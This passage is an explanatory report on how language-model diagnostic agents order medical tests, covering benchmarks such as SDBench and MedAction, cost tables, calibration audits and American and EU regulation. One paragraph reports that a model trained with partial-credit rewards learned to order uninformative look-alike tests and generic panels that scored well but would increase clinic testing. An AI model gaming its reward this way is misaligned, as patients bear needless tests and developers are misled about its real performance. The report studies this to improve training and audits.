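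Those experiments covered kidney disease, hepatitis C and diabetes, plus a set of simulated cases, with about 1,000 patients in all. The agent could order up to three tests. With the strictest of three stopping rules, GPT-4o ordered an average of 1.0 tests for kidney disease, 1.7 for diabetes and 2.3 for hepatitis C. Three clinicians and two senior medical students reviewed a sample of the agent's choices and considered 94.5% of them reasonable. These results are encouraging for common diseases diagnosed from routine measurements, but they are weak evidence about diseases with a probability of 1%.

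Low probabilities also make the simulation harder. If the model simulated ten results for the woman's blood test, all ten would be negative more than half the time, and the test would look almost worthless. ACTMED avoids this problem by having the language model simulate patients both with and without the disease, but this can overstate the test's value. If half of the simulated results came from patients with the tumor, the expected gain would be about 0.14, six times too high. The results need weights that reflect her actual 1% probability of having the tumor.

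### Putting a price on tests

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* charges an agent in dollars for visits and tests. Its benchmark, SDBench, uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The agent starts with two or three sentences about the patient, and a second language model with the full case reveals only what the agent asks for. Each $300 visit covers all the questions the agent asks before its next test. Test prices come from a large American health system.

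| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 general physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

OpenAI's o3 correctly diagnosed many more cases than the older GPT-4o but spent almost three times as much. The extra spending came to about $17,000 for each additional correct diagnosis.

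Microsoft's MAI-DxO reduces the cost of testing without retraining, by instructing one model to play five roles. The first keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses with their probabilities, the second chooses up to three tests that best distinguish between them, and the third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth proposes cheaper alternatives and can veto expensive tests that are unlikely to help. The fifth checks the others' work for consistency. In the version with a budget, a separate program estimates the price of each test ordered and the total so far, and the model can cancel tests after seeing the price.

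One case shows how this can save money. A patient in the hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain MRI and an EEG, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO considered poisons available in a hospital and asked the patient about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests. It then confirmed the diagnosis with a blood test, at a total cost of $795.

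Combining several panels instead of using the budget raised accuracy by 5.6 percentage points and cost $4,788 more per case, or about $85,000 per additional correct diagnosis. SDBench counts all correct diagnoses equally, though that much could be well worth spending to find a curable tumor and wasted on a disease without a treatment.

Microsoft published newer results in *Science* in October 2026, along with the announcement *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The South Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네* that MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the 304 cases correctly, compared with 22% for general physicians working alone and 36% for those who could use textbooks and the internet. Letting physicians use references removed one objection to the earlier comparison, and the gap was still large. However, the physicians were still generalists, and in a real hospital they could have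 consulted specialists.

On a second set of cases, from patients admitted through American emergency departments, MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%. These cases are better evidence about ordinary practice than journal cases, because nobody chose them for being instructive. But patients sick enough to be admitted are still very different from those an emergency department sends home, for whom it is often right to order no tests.

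### Training an agent on whole investigations

MAI-DxO relies on instructions, whereas *MedAction* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to carry out an investigation. It turned 2,896 published case reports into simulated patients, and the model sees a test's result only if it orders that test.

They trained the larger of their two models by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for the right final diagnosis, up to 0.4 for useful tests, and a small deduction for repeating tests under another name. A test earns credit only if it appears in the case report and the model's leading diagnosis afterward is no farther from the right one than before, as measured on a map of related diseases. By the end of training, 4.6% of the model's tests led it farther from the right diagnosis, compared with 15.2% under a simpler reward for ordering the same tests as the report.

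Hsu and colleagues estimated the cost of tests in 100 cases of rare or uncommon diseases, using American Medicare prices:

| Model | Correct | Average cost per case | Cost per correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model before training | 46% | $841 | $1,827 |
| o3-mini | 62% | $1,162 | $1,875 |
| Trained model | 70% | $1,011 | $1,444 |

The trained model spent more than the base model because it investigated for longer, but less than o3-mini, which took about the same number of steps. The reward didn't include prices, so the savings over o3-mini probably came from choosing tests that helped with the diagnosis. Adding prices to the reward might lower costs further.

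A clinician who did not know which model had ordered the tests also reviewed 100 cases for the smaller model, which learned by imitating good investigations. The clinician judged 18.4% of its tests redundant, compared with 49.1% before training and 35.8% for o3-mini.

When Hsu and colleagues gave partial credit for tests or diagnoses that resembled the right ones, the model learned to order similar tests that didn't answer the question, or to name a wrong disease in the right organ. Without a training term that encouraged variety, the model tended to order the same common panels for every patient. Both habits would score well in training but increase testing in a clinic.

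Case reports are also a poor guide to which tests are reasonable. If the model orders a routine test that the report doesn't mention, the simulator returns "unavailable", and the model uses up a turn without getting credit. A model trained this way could learn to skip the ordinary test that would explain most patients' symptoms and go straight to the unusual one that made the case worth publishing.

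### Looking up the guideline

For imaging, an agent can rely on rules written by experts. *Evaluating acute image ordering for real-world patient cases via language model alignment* (Yao, Chae and colleagues, 2025) uses the American College of Radiology's guidelines, which cover 224 topics such as chronic cough. A language model reads a one-sentence description of the patient and picks the topic, and an ordinary program looks up the recommended scan. This was far more accurate than asking the model to name a scan directly, and it led to fewer unnecessary scans and fewer missed ones.

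Yao and colleagues then compared the method with the scans that doctors had actually ordered for 117 emergency admissions:

| | Doctors | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of scans ordered | 39.3% | 58.0% | 61.5% |
| Patients who needed no scan but got one | 7.8% | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| Patients who needed a scan but got none | 6.0% | 3.4% | 6.0% |
| Scans per patient | 1.41 | 1.83 | 1.54 |

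Claude ordered 30% more scans than the doctors, but its rate of unnecessary imaging was slightly lower. This is possible because a patient counts as having unnecessary imaging only if the guideline recommends no scan at all. If a patient needed one scan and got a second, pointless one, the second doesn't count, although it can reveal an incidental finding just as easily.

In the online exercise, 23 medical students and 7 emergency residents chose a correct scan in 15.8% of cases without the model's advice and 25.0% with it. The advice didn't significantly change how often they ordered an unnecessary scan or missed a necessary one. They had about a minute per case and a menu of 1,150 scans, which partly explains the low scores.

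The biggest weakness for unlikely diagnoses is in the lookup. The guideline for blood clots in the lungs gives different recommendations depending on the probability of a clot. A patient with a low or intermediate probability and a negative D-dimer blood test needs no scan. Yao and colleagues kept only one version of each topic, and for this one they chose the high-probability version. Everyone the model assigned to the topic would therefore get a recommendation for a scan, including patients who shouldn't have one under the guideline. A better system would estimate the probability first and use it to choose the version.

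### What the price of a test leaves out

SDBench and MedAction add up the prices of the tests an agent orders before it reaches a diagnosis. They don't count the biopsy that follows a false positive, the referral for an incidental finding or the weeks a patient spends worrying about a result.

In the earlier example, most of the harm came from false positives, not from the blood test itself. An agent charged only for the test would see less than a third of the total harm, and its testing threshold would be too low:

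| | Threshold if treatment gives 1,000 days | Threshold if treatment gives 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only the test itself | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Also counting false positives | 0.4% | 3.8% |

With the weaker treatment, the agent would test a patient with a 2% chance of disease, even though the test would do more harm than good.

Developers could correct for this by penalizing the agent for a test's expected consequences when it orders the test. In the example, the penalty would be one day for the test plus 2.5 days for the 5% risk of losing 50 days to a false positive. For a scan, the penalty should also include the expected harm of incidental findings. These figures would be rough, but leaving them out amounts to assuming they are zero.

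SDBench makes some of these harms hard to see. When an agent orders a test that the original case doesn't mention, the second language model generates a result that fits the rest of the case. This prevents the agent from guessing which tests matter, but an unnecessary scan then usually produces a result consistent with the true diagnosis, whereas a real scan might reveal a harmless mass in a kidney.

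### Whether the savings carry over to ordinary patients

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* acknowledges that none of the patients in SDBench's 304 cases is healthy or has a harmless complaint, so the benchmark can't measure false positives. The 70% saving compared with o3 was therefore measured only on patients who needed investigation. In general practice, most of the possible savings come from not starting an investigation.

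The difference could be very large. If 10 of every 1,000 patients had a disease that required a long investigation, and an agent spent $2,396 on every patient, it would spend about $240,000 per patient with the disease. A good agent would stop much earlier for the other 990, but training only on patients with a disease to find doesn't teach an agent when to stop. MedAction has the same problem because its training reward never gives credit for concluding that a patient needs no tests.

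*Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED Using eTriggers* reports that in earlier research on real emergency notes, language models tended to be too cautious, catching more of the patients who needed care but also raising more false alarms. It also cites a review that found only 5% of evaluations of language models in health care used real patient data, and few examined calibration.

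EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the new MAI-DxO results come from a simulation and don't establish any effect on patients. Microsoft is starting a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. To find out whether MAI-DxO really saves money, the researchers would need to include people who turn out to have nothing serious and add up the cost of everything that follows the first test.

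## Auditing probabilities, tests and missed diagnoses

A hospital that buys a diagnosis generator usually can't see how the developer trained it, but it can check the program on its own patients. It should start by checking the probabilities, because this doesn't affect anyone's care. It can then compare the tests the program recommends with those patients need, and finally measure what doctors order once they have the program and what happens to their patients.

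### Checking low probabilities on ordinary patients

The auditor runs the program on every patient who comes to the clinic in a set period, including people with colds and sore backs, because a collection of difficult cases would have the wrong base rates. The program has to record every diagnosis and its probability before anyone knows the outcome. Later, the auditor groups the diagnoses by stated probability and counts how many in each group were correct.

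Calibration is often summarized as the average gap between stated and observed frequencies, which can hide large errors at low probabilities. Suppose an audit of 20,000 suggestions gives these results:

| Stated probability | Suggestions | Proved correct | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% |
| 3% | 4,000 | 40 | 1% |
| 20% | 4,000 | 800 | 20% |
| 60% | 2,000 | 1,200 | 60% |

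The 1% estimates are five times too high, even though the average gap is only 0.8 percentage points. In the earlier example with the better treatment, the testing threshold was 0.4%, so a doctor who trusted the program would test all 10,000 patients in the first row. Only 0.2% of them have the disease, and testing them all would lose about 17,000 days of healthy life.

Calibration charts often divide predicted probabilities into ten equal ranges, and almost every rare disease falls in the lowest one, 0 to 10%. An audit needs several ranges below 5%, with boundaries at the thresholds that matter. For the earlier example, the boundaries could be 0.1%, 0.4%, 1% and 3.8%.

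Small groups need many patients. If 10 of 1,000 diagnoses given 1% prove correct, the 95% confidence interval still runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%:

| Correct diagnoses among those given 1% | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 10 of 1,000 | 0.5–1.8% |
| 50 of 5,000 | 0.8–1.3% |
| 100 of 10,000 | 0.8–1.2% |

A sample of 1,000 patients is enough to decide whether to test if the threshold is 0.4% or 3.8%, because the whole interval lies between those values, but it is not enough if the threshold is 1%. To know a frequency to within about a fifth of its value, the auditor needs roughly 100 correct diagnoses. That takes about 10,000 patients at a probability of 1% and 100,000 at 0.1%.

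For a single disease, this is rarely feasible. In the earlier example, about 6 in 100 patients had the spells and therefore a 1% chance of the disease, so an audit would have to follow about 165,000 patients to include 10,000 of them. Auditors can pool different diseases that received the same probability, but then errors can cancel out. If half of the diagnoses given 1% are for a disease that 2% of those patients have, and the other half are for a disease that none of them has, the pooled frequency is still 1%. Reporting groups of related diseases separately helps. The auditor should also count the patients who turned out to have a disease the program never listed, since a calibration chart doesn't include them.

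Phrases need the same check. Suppose the program calls 2,000 diagnoses "unlikely" and 30 of them, or 1.5%, prove correct. Readers in the review by Andreadis and colleagues took the word to mean 18% on average, so it would mislead people even if the program used it consistently. The program may also use it inconsistently. If 0.1% of the diagnoses in one half of that group proved correct and 2.9% in the other half, the same word would describe patients on both sides of the 0.4% threshold.

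### Net benefit

A program's probabilities are useful if they lead to better decisions about whom to test. Net benefit, the rescaled version of the threshold formula mentioned earlier, measures this:

*net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) × p / (1 − p)*

Here *n* is the number of patients and *p* is the testing threshold. Of the patients the program would test, *TP* have the disease and *FP* don't. The last factor converts false positives into the same unit as cases found. At a threshold of 1% it is 1/99, so finding one case is worth testing 99 people who don't have the disease.

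Suppose 100 of 100,000 patients have a disease. Tool A would test 80 of them and 5,000 people without it. Tool B would test 50 of them and 500 people without it. At a threshold of 0.4%, the factor is about 1/249, so tool A scores 80 − 5,000/249, or about 60 per 100,000 patients. This is equivalent to finding 60 cases without testing anyone unnecessarily.

| Net benefit per 100,000 patients | Tool A | Tool B | Test everyone | Test no one |
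|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.4% | 60 | 48 | −301 | 0 |
| Threshold 3.8% | −118 | 30 | −3,846 | 0 |

With the better treatment, tool A adds about 54,000 days of healthy life compared with using no tool, and tool B adds about 43,000. With the weaker treatment, tool B adds about 2,700 days, but tool A causes a loss of about 10,000. An auditor who compared only sensitivity would choose tool A with either treatment, and one who compared only positive predictive value would choose tool B, because neither measure accounts for how much the treatment helps.

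Because doctors and patients disagree about thresholds for testing, auditors should calculate net benefit for a range of them. They should also compare the program with the decisions doctors make without it, since a program can have a higher net benefit than testing no one and still do worse than the doctors it advises. A blood test and a scan need separate calculations because they have different thresholds.

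### Expert panels that label tests

Calculating net benefit requires knowing who had the disease. Many routine tests have several purposes, and for these a panel of experts can judge whether each test made sense given what was known at the time.

Zayed, Frans and Delvaux (2025), in *Evaluating large language models as clinical laboratory test recommenders*, used such panels to grade GPT-4o on 15 simulated patients, ten in general practice and five in an emergency department. Each panel had three clinicians and a laboratory specialist. The panels labeled tests from a Belgian hospital's menu of 1,259 as essential (critical for diagnosis or management), conditional (useful but not critical) or unnecessary. They used the Delphi method, in which experts rate independently, receive feedback and rate again. After three rounds, panel members met to settle the remaining disagreements, and a label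 needed the support of three of the four.

| | Plain instructions | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended tests that the panel considered essential or conditional | 68% | 82% |
| Essential and conditional tests that GPT-4o recommended | 51% | 41% |

GPT-4o left out about half of the tests the panels wanted, which was a larger problem than the unnecessary tests it added. The real risk may be smaller, because many of the omissions were routine blood measurements that doctors elsewhere order as a group, an option this hospital's menu didn't offer. Overall accuracy was above 98% with either set of instructions, because leaving out an unnecessary test counts as correct and almost all of the 1,259 tests on the menu are unnecessary for a given patient. A hospital should not accept that figure as evidence that a program orders tests well.

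One simulated patient was a 60-year-old man with fatigue, pallor and dark stools. GPT-4o recommended a test for hidden blood in the stool in all ten runs with each set of instructions, but none of the four experts had suggested it. The examination had already found black, tarry stool, which usually means bleeding, so the test would have added little.

Some of the tests that a panel rejects are debatable. In 44% of the instances where GPT-4o recommended a test the panel judged unnecessary, at least one expert had proposed the same test in the first round. The other 56%, which no expert had proposed in that round, are stronger evidence of overtesting. On average, only 41% of the tests on two experts' combined initial lists appeared on both, so a single reviewer would be a poor standard.

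The cases are weak evidence for an audit of overtesting because GPT-4o wrote them and because Zayed and colleagues designed them to call for a challenging set of tests. They can't show how the model treats someone who needs none. The panel can also overestimate the probability of disease, as other doctors tend to, and experts who think a disease has a 10% probability when it has a 1% probability will label its test essential. A hospital can reduce this problem by giving the panel observed frequencies. It should also hide the final diagnosis and the program's recommendations, because a test looks more reasonable to someone who knows it found something.

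### What to count once doctors use the program

Once doctors have the program, the hospital can count their tests and diagnoses directly. Each measure can mislead if used alone:

| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tests per 100 patients | All tests for the diseases concerned, whether or not the program recommended them | A fall may mean that doctors are missing cases |
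| Yield per test | New diagnoses divided by tests | The average can hide a poor yield from the extra tests |
| Follow-up procedures | Scans, biopsies and hospital stays in the year after the first test | Some of them find a dangerous disease |
| Time to diagnosis | From the first visit with symptoms to the confirmed diagnosis | It can rise when the program finds patients whom doctors had missed for years |
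| Missed cases | Patients diagnosed later whose findings were already in the record | It leaves out people who never get a diagnosis |

Suppose doctors without the program order 300 tests among 10,000 patients and find six cases, a yield of 2%. With the program they order 500 tests and find seven, a yield of 1.4%, which still looks acceptable. But the 200 extra tests find only one more case, a yield of 0.5%. That is barely enough to justify testing with the better treatment and far too low with the weaker one. A difference of one case could also be due to chance, so a hospital would need much larger numbers to draw a conclusion.

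The average time to diagnosis can rise even when care improves. If ten patients a year get a diagnosis after an average of two years, and the program finds five more who have been ill for ten years, the average rises from 2 to 4.7 years. The hospital can avoid this by counting only patients whose symptoms began after it introduced the program and comparing them with similar patients from before, but for slow diseases this comparison will take years.

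### Silent running, staggered introduction and randomized trials

In silent running, the program analyzes patients but nobody treating them sees the results. Dutta and colleagues tested the Epic sepsis model this way. A hospital can check calibration and count the alerts doctors would have received, without exposing anyone to bad advice. But it can't learn whether the advice would have led doctors to order more tests.

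In a staggered introduction, clinics start using the program at different times, ideally in random order, as in the trial of notes on spine scans. Researchers compare clinics that already have the program with those still waiting, and also compare each clinic with its own past. This design suits a hospital group that plans to give every clinic the program anyway. The analysis has to allow for other changes over time, such as a new scanner or a bad flu season, which would otherwise look like effects of the program.

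The most convincing design is a randomized trial in which one group never gets the program during the study, since both groups go through the same other changes at the same time. Randomizing doctors or clinics is usually better than randomizing individual patients, because a doctor who learns from the program to think of pheochromocytoma may also test patients assigned to ordinary care.

Extra diagnoses are much harder to detect than extra tests. A trial with about 1,500 patients in each group would be large enough to detect the rise in CT use considered earlier. But suppose a disease affects 1 in 1,000 patients and a program raises the share of cases recognized from 42% to 69%. Researchers would need about 120,000 patients in each group to have the same chance of detecting that improvement. A realistic plan is to count tests and follow-up procedures in a trial and look for missed cases over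 several years in records from many hospitals.

### Why untested patients distort the results

All these measures depend on knowing who has the disease, and a patient who never has the test rarely receives the diagnosis. The resulting error is called verification bias. Suppose a program correctly gives 10,000 patients a 1% probability. Doctors test the 2,000 who worry them most, using a test with 90% sensitivity, and a few of the other patients get a diagnosis later in some other way:

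| | Patients | Have the disease | Receive the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 2,000 | 60 | 54 |
| Not tested | 8,000 | 40 | 4 |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 58 |

The program's estimates were right, but an auditor who counts everyone finds a frequency of about 0.6% and concludes that they were too high, while one who counts only the tested patients finds 2.7% and concludes that they were too low.

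The bias can also make a program seem to miss almost no cases. If doctors had chosen those 2,000 patients because the program flagged them, 54 of the 58 recorded cases would be flagged, giving an apparent sensitivity of 93% when the true sensitivity is 60%.

The most direct remedy is to test a random sample of the patients whom doctors would not have tested. If 1,000 of the 8,000 untested patients had the test, it would find four or five cases. Multiplying by eight gives about 36, and adding the 54 found among the tested patients gives 90. Dividing by the test's sensitivity gives the true total of 100. But an estimate based on four or five cases is imprecise, and the sample exposes people to a test that their doctors thought they didn't need. This is easier to defend for a blood test than for a biopsy, and for patients just below the testing threshold than for those far below it. The Nigerian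 researchers partly applied this remedy when they offered tests to patients with relevant symptoms.

Longer follow-up also helps, especially if the hospital can link its records to disease registries and other hospitals. A quarter of the patients in the European survey waited more than five years for a diagnosis, so a one-year audit would count many people with a rare disease as not having it.

A statistical correction can use existing records to estimate how many untested patients have the disease. If doctors test one in four patients with a certain combination of age, symptoms and blood pressure, each tested patient of that kind counts as four. This works only if the records contain everything that influenced the doctors' choice. If doctors tested the patients who looked pale but didn't record the paleness, the correction will overestimate this number. It also can't estimate the disease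 rate in a group of patients whom nobody tests.

### Differences between patient groups

The audit should repeat the checks by sex, age, ethnicity and language, because a program with good overall results can still work badly for one group. If a group makes up a tenth of the patients, the audit has to be ten times as large to measure the program's results for that group with the same precision.

Verification bias can make a program look fair when it is not. Suppose men and women with certain symptoms both have a 1% chance of a disease, but doctors at a hospital diagnose 80% of the men's cases and only 30% of the women's. A program trained on the hospital's records will estimate the risk at 0.8% for men and 0.3% for women, and an audit using those records will find it calibrated for both. If the threshold for testing is 0.4%, men will get the test and women won't, so the women's cases will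 continue to go undiagnosed. Testing a random sample of men and women with these symptoms would reveal the error.

### Changes after a model update

Calibration can also worsen after an audit, because the mix of patients changes, laboratories replace their equipment or the developer updates the model. A hospital that uses a language model over the internet may not be told about an update, so the program should store the model's version with every suggestion.

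The hospital can detect a change in the program's probabilities before patients' outcomes are known. It can run each new version on the same set of past cases and compare the results. It can also track how often the program gives a rare disease at least a certain probability. If the old version gave pheochromocytoma a probability of at least 1% in 6 of every 100 patients and the new one does so in 12, the number of blood tests may double long before anyone can check which version is right.

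Some variation is normal even without an update. When Zayed and colleagues ran GPT-4o repeatedly on the same case, any two of its test lists shared only 62–67% of the tests that appeared on either. The auditor should therefore run each version several times per case before attributing a difference to the update. An important new version should also run alongside the old one before doctors see its advice.

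### What American regulators require

Under American law, decision-support software for clinicians is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyze images or signals such as heart tracings, and it must work with medical information, support a health professional's decision, and let that professional review the basis for its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance in effect since January 29.

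The FDA is lenient toward prioritized lists of diagnostic options, which can meet the third criterion. One of its examples of software that isn't a device uses a patient's symptoms to give a clinician a prioritized list of tests to consider. The FDA also describes a program that produces a differential diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. The program may name several diseases, or only one if the alternatives are highly improbable. It falls under enforcement discretion, meaning that the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. The FDA still treats software as a device if it lists possible diagnoses based on an image, raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke, or advises patients instead of professionals, but it doesn't enforce the rules for some patient software.

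Disease-specific risk scores have become easier to offer. The FDA's 2022 guidance said that a risk probability for a specific disease failed the third criterion. The 2026 version deletes this statement, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. The FDA now extends enforcement discretion to programs that predict a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, unless they predict one within the next 24 hours or use genetic data without established relevance.

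In the case of the woman with the spells, the 2022 wording gave a developer a legal reason to list "pheochromocytoma" without the 1% probability, the version a physician is most likely to misread. That reason is now weaker, though none of the FDA's examples is a probability for a rare disease. FDA Law Blog notes that the agency can withdraw its enforcement discretion if it sees a need.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by describing their data and validation results and by having the software point out missing patient information. It doesn't ask how many tests the software causes. In one example, a program suggests follow-up after a mammogram, and its developer reports how well it detects cancer with further imaging and biopsies. The FDA would regulate the program as a device because the developer doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, the makeup of the data or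 the variables behind each recommendation. The agency doesn't consider the number of additional scans and biopsies in that decision.

The FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on January 7, according to *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026), a note by the law firm Sheppard Mullin. The guidance issued three weeks later still refers developers to the withdrawn document.

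New rules for generative AI devices may follow. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess these devices' risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterward. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports more than 500 responses. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the framework under discussion, which sorts devices by how independently they act and how consequential an error would be. An agent that orders its own tests would rank higher on independence than a program that only names diseases. The agency has so far only asked for feedback, so developers have no new duties.

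A separate American rule covers predictive tools in certified medical record software. Since January 2025, developers have had to give users 31 items of information about each tool, including its intended patients, known risks, validation, performance and monitoring plans. A new rule removes this requirement and the developers' duty to manage the tools' risks, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology issued the change in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). It takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office's review of the same name.

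The office argued that the information should be removed because clinicians rarely opened it during care and compliance discouraged investment. Nonalgorithmic accepts the first point but replies that the main readers were the hospital staff who choose software and oversee its safety. These staff can still demand the same information in a purchase contract. However, the 31 items mainly described the tool and how well it predicted, and none required a developer to count the tests doctors ordered because of it.

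### What the European Union requires

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 covers more of this software. Under its Rule 11, software that provides information for diagnostic decisions is at least class IIa, which means an outside body must assess it before sale. The class is higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. A diagnosis generator that is exempt from device regulation in the United States because a clinician can review its reasoning may need this assessment in the EU.

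Manufacturers must show that a device's benefits outweigh its risks and collect data on its performance and safety for as long as it is in use. Unnecessary biopsies could count among those risks, and an assessor could ask about them. But the regulation doesn't specifically require manufacturers to measure test ordering, so a manufacturer could monitor diagnostic accuracy and complaints without counting tests.

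The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for AI in medical devices that need outside assessment. Developers will have to state accuracy measures in the instructions, examine their data for bias, design the system so that people can oversee it, and monitor its performance after sale. These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. They were due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year. The act doesn't require calibration at low probabilities or a count of the tests that follow a suggestion.

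None of these American or European rules requires anyone to measure test ordering. A hospital that wants this data will have to collect it itself or make it a condition of purchase, along with calibration results for predicted probabilities below 5% and advance notice of every model update.
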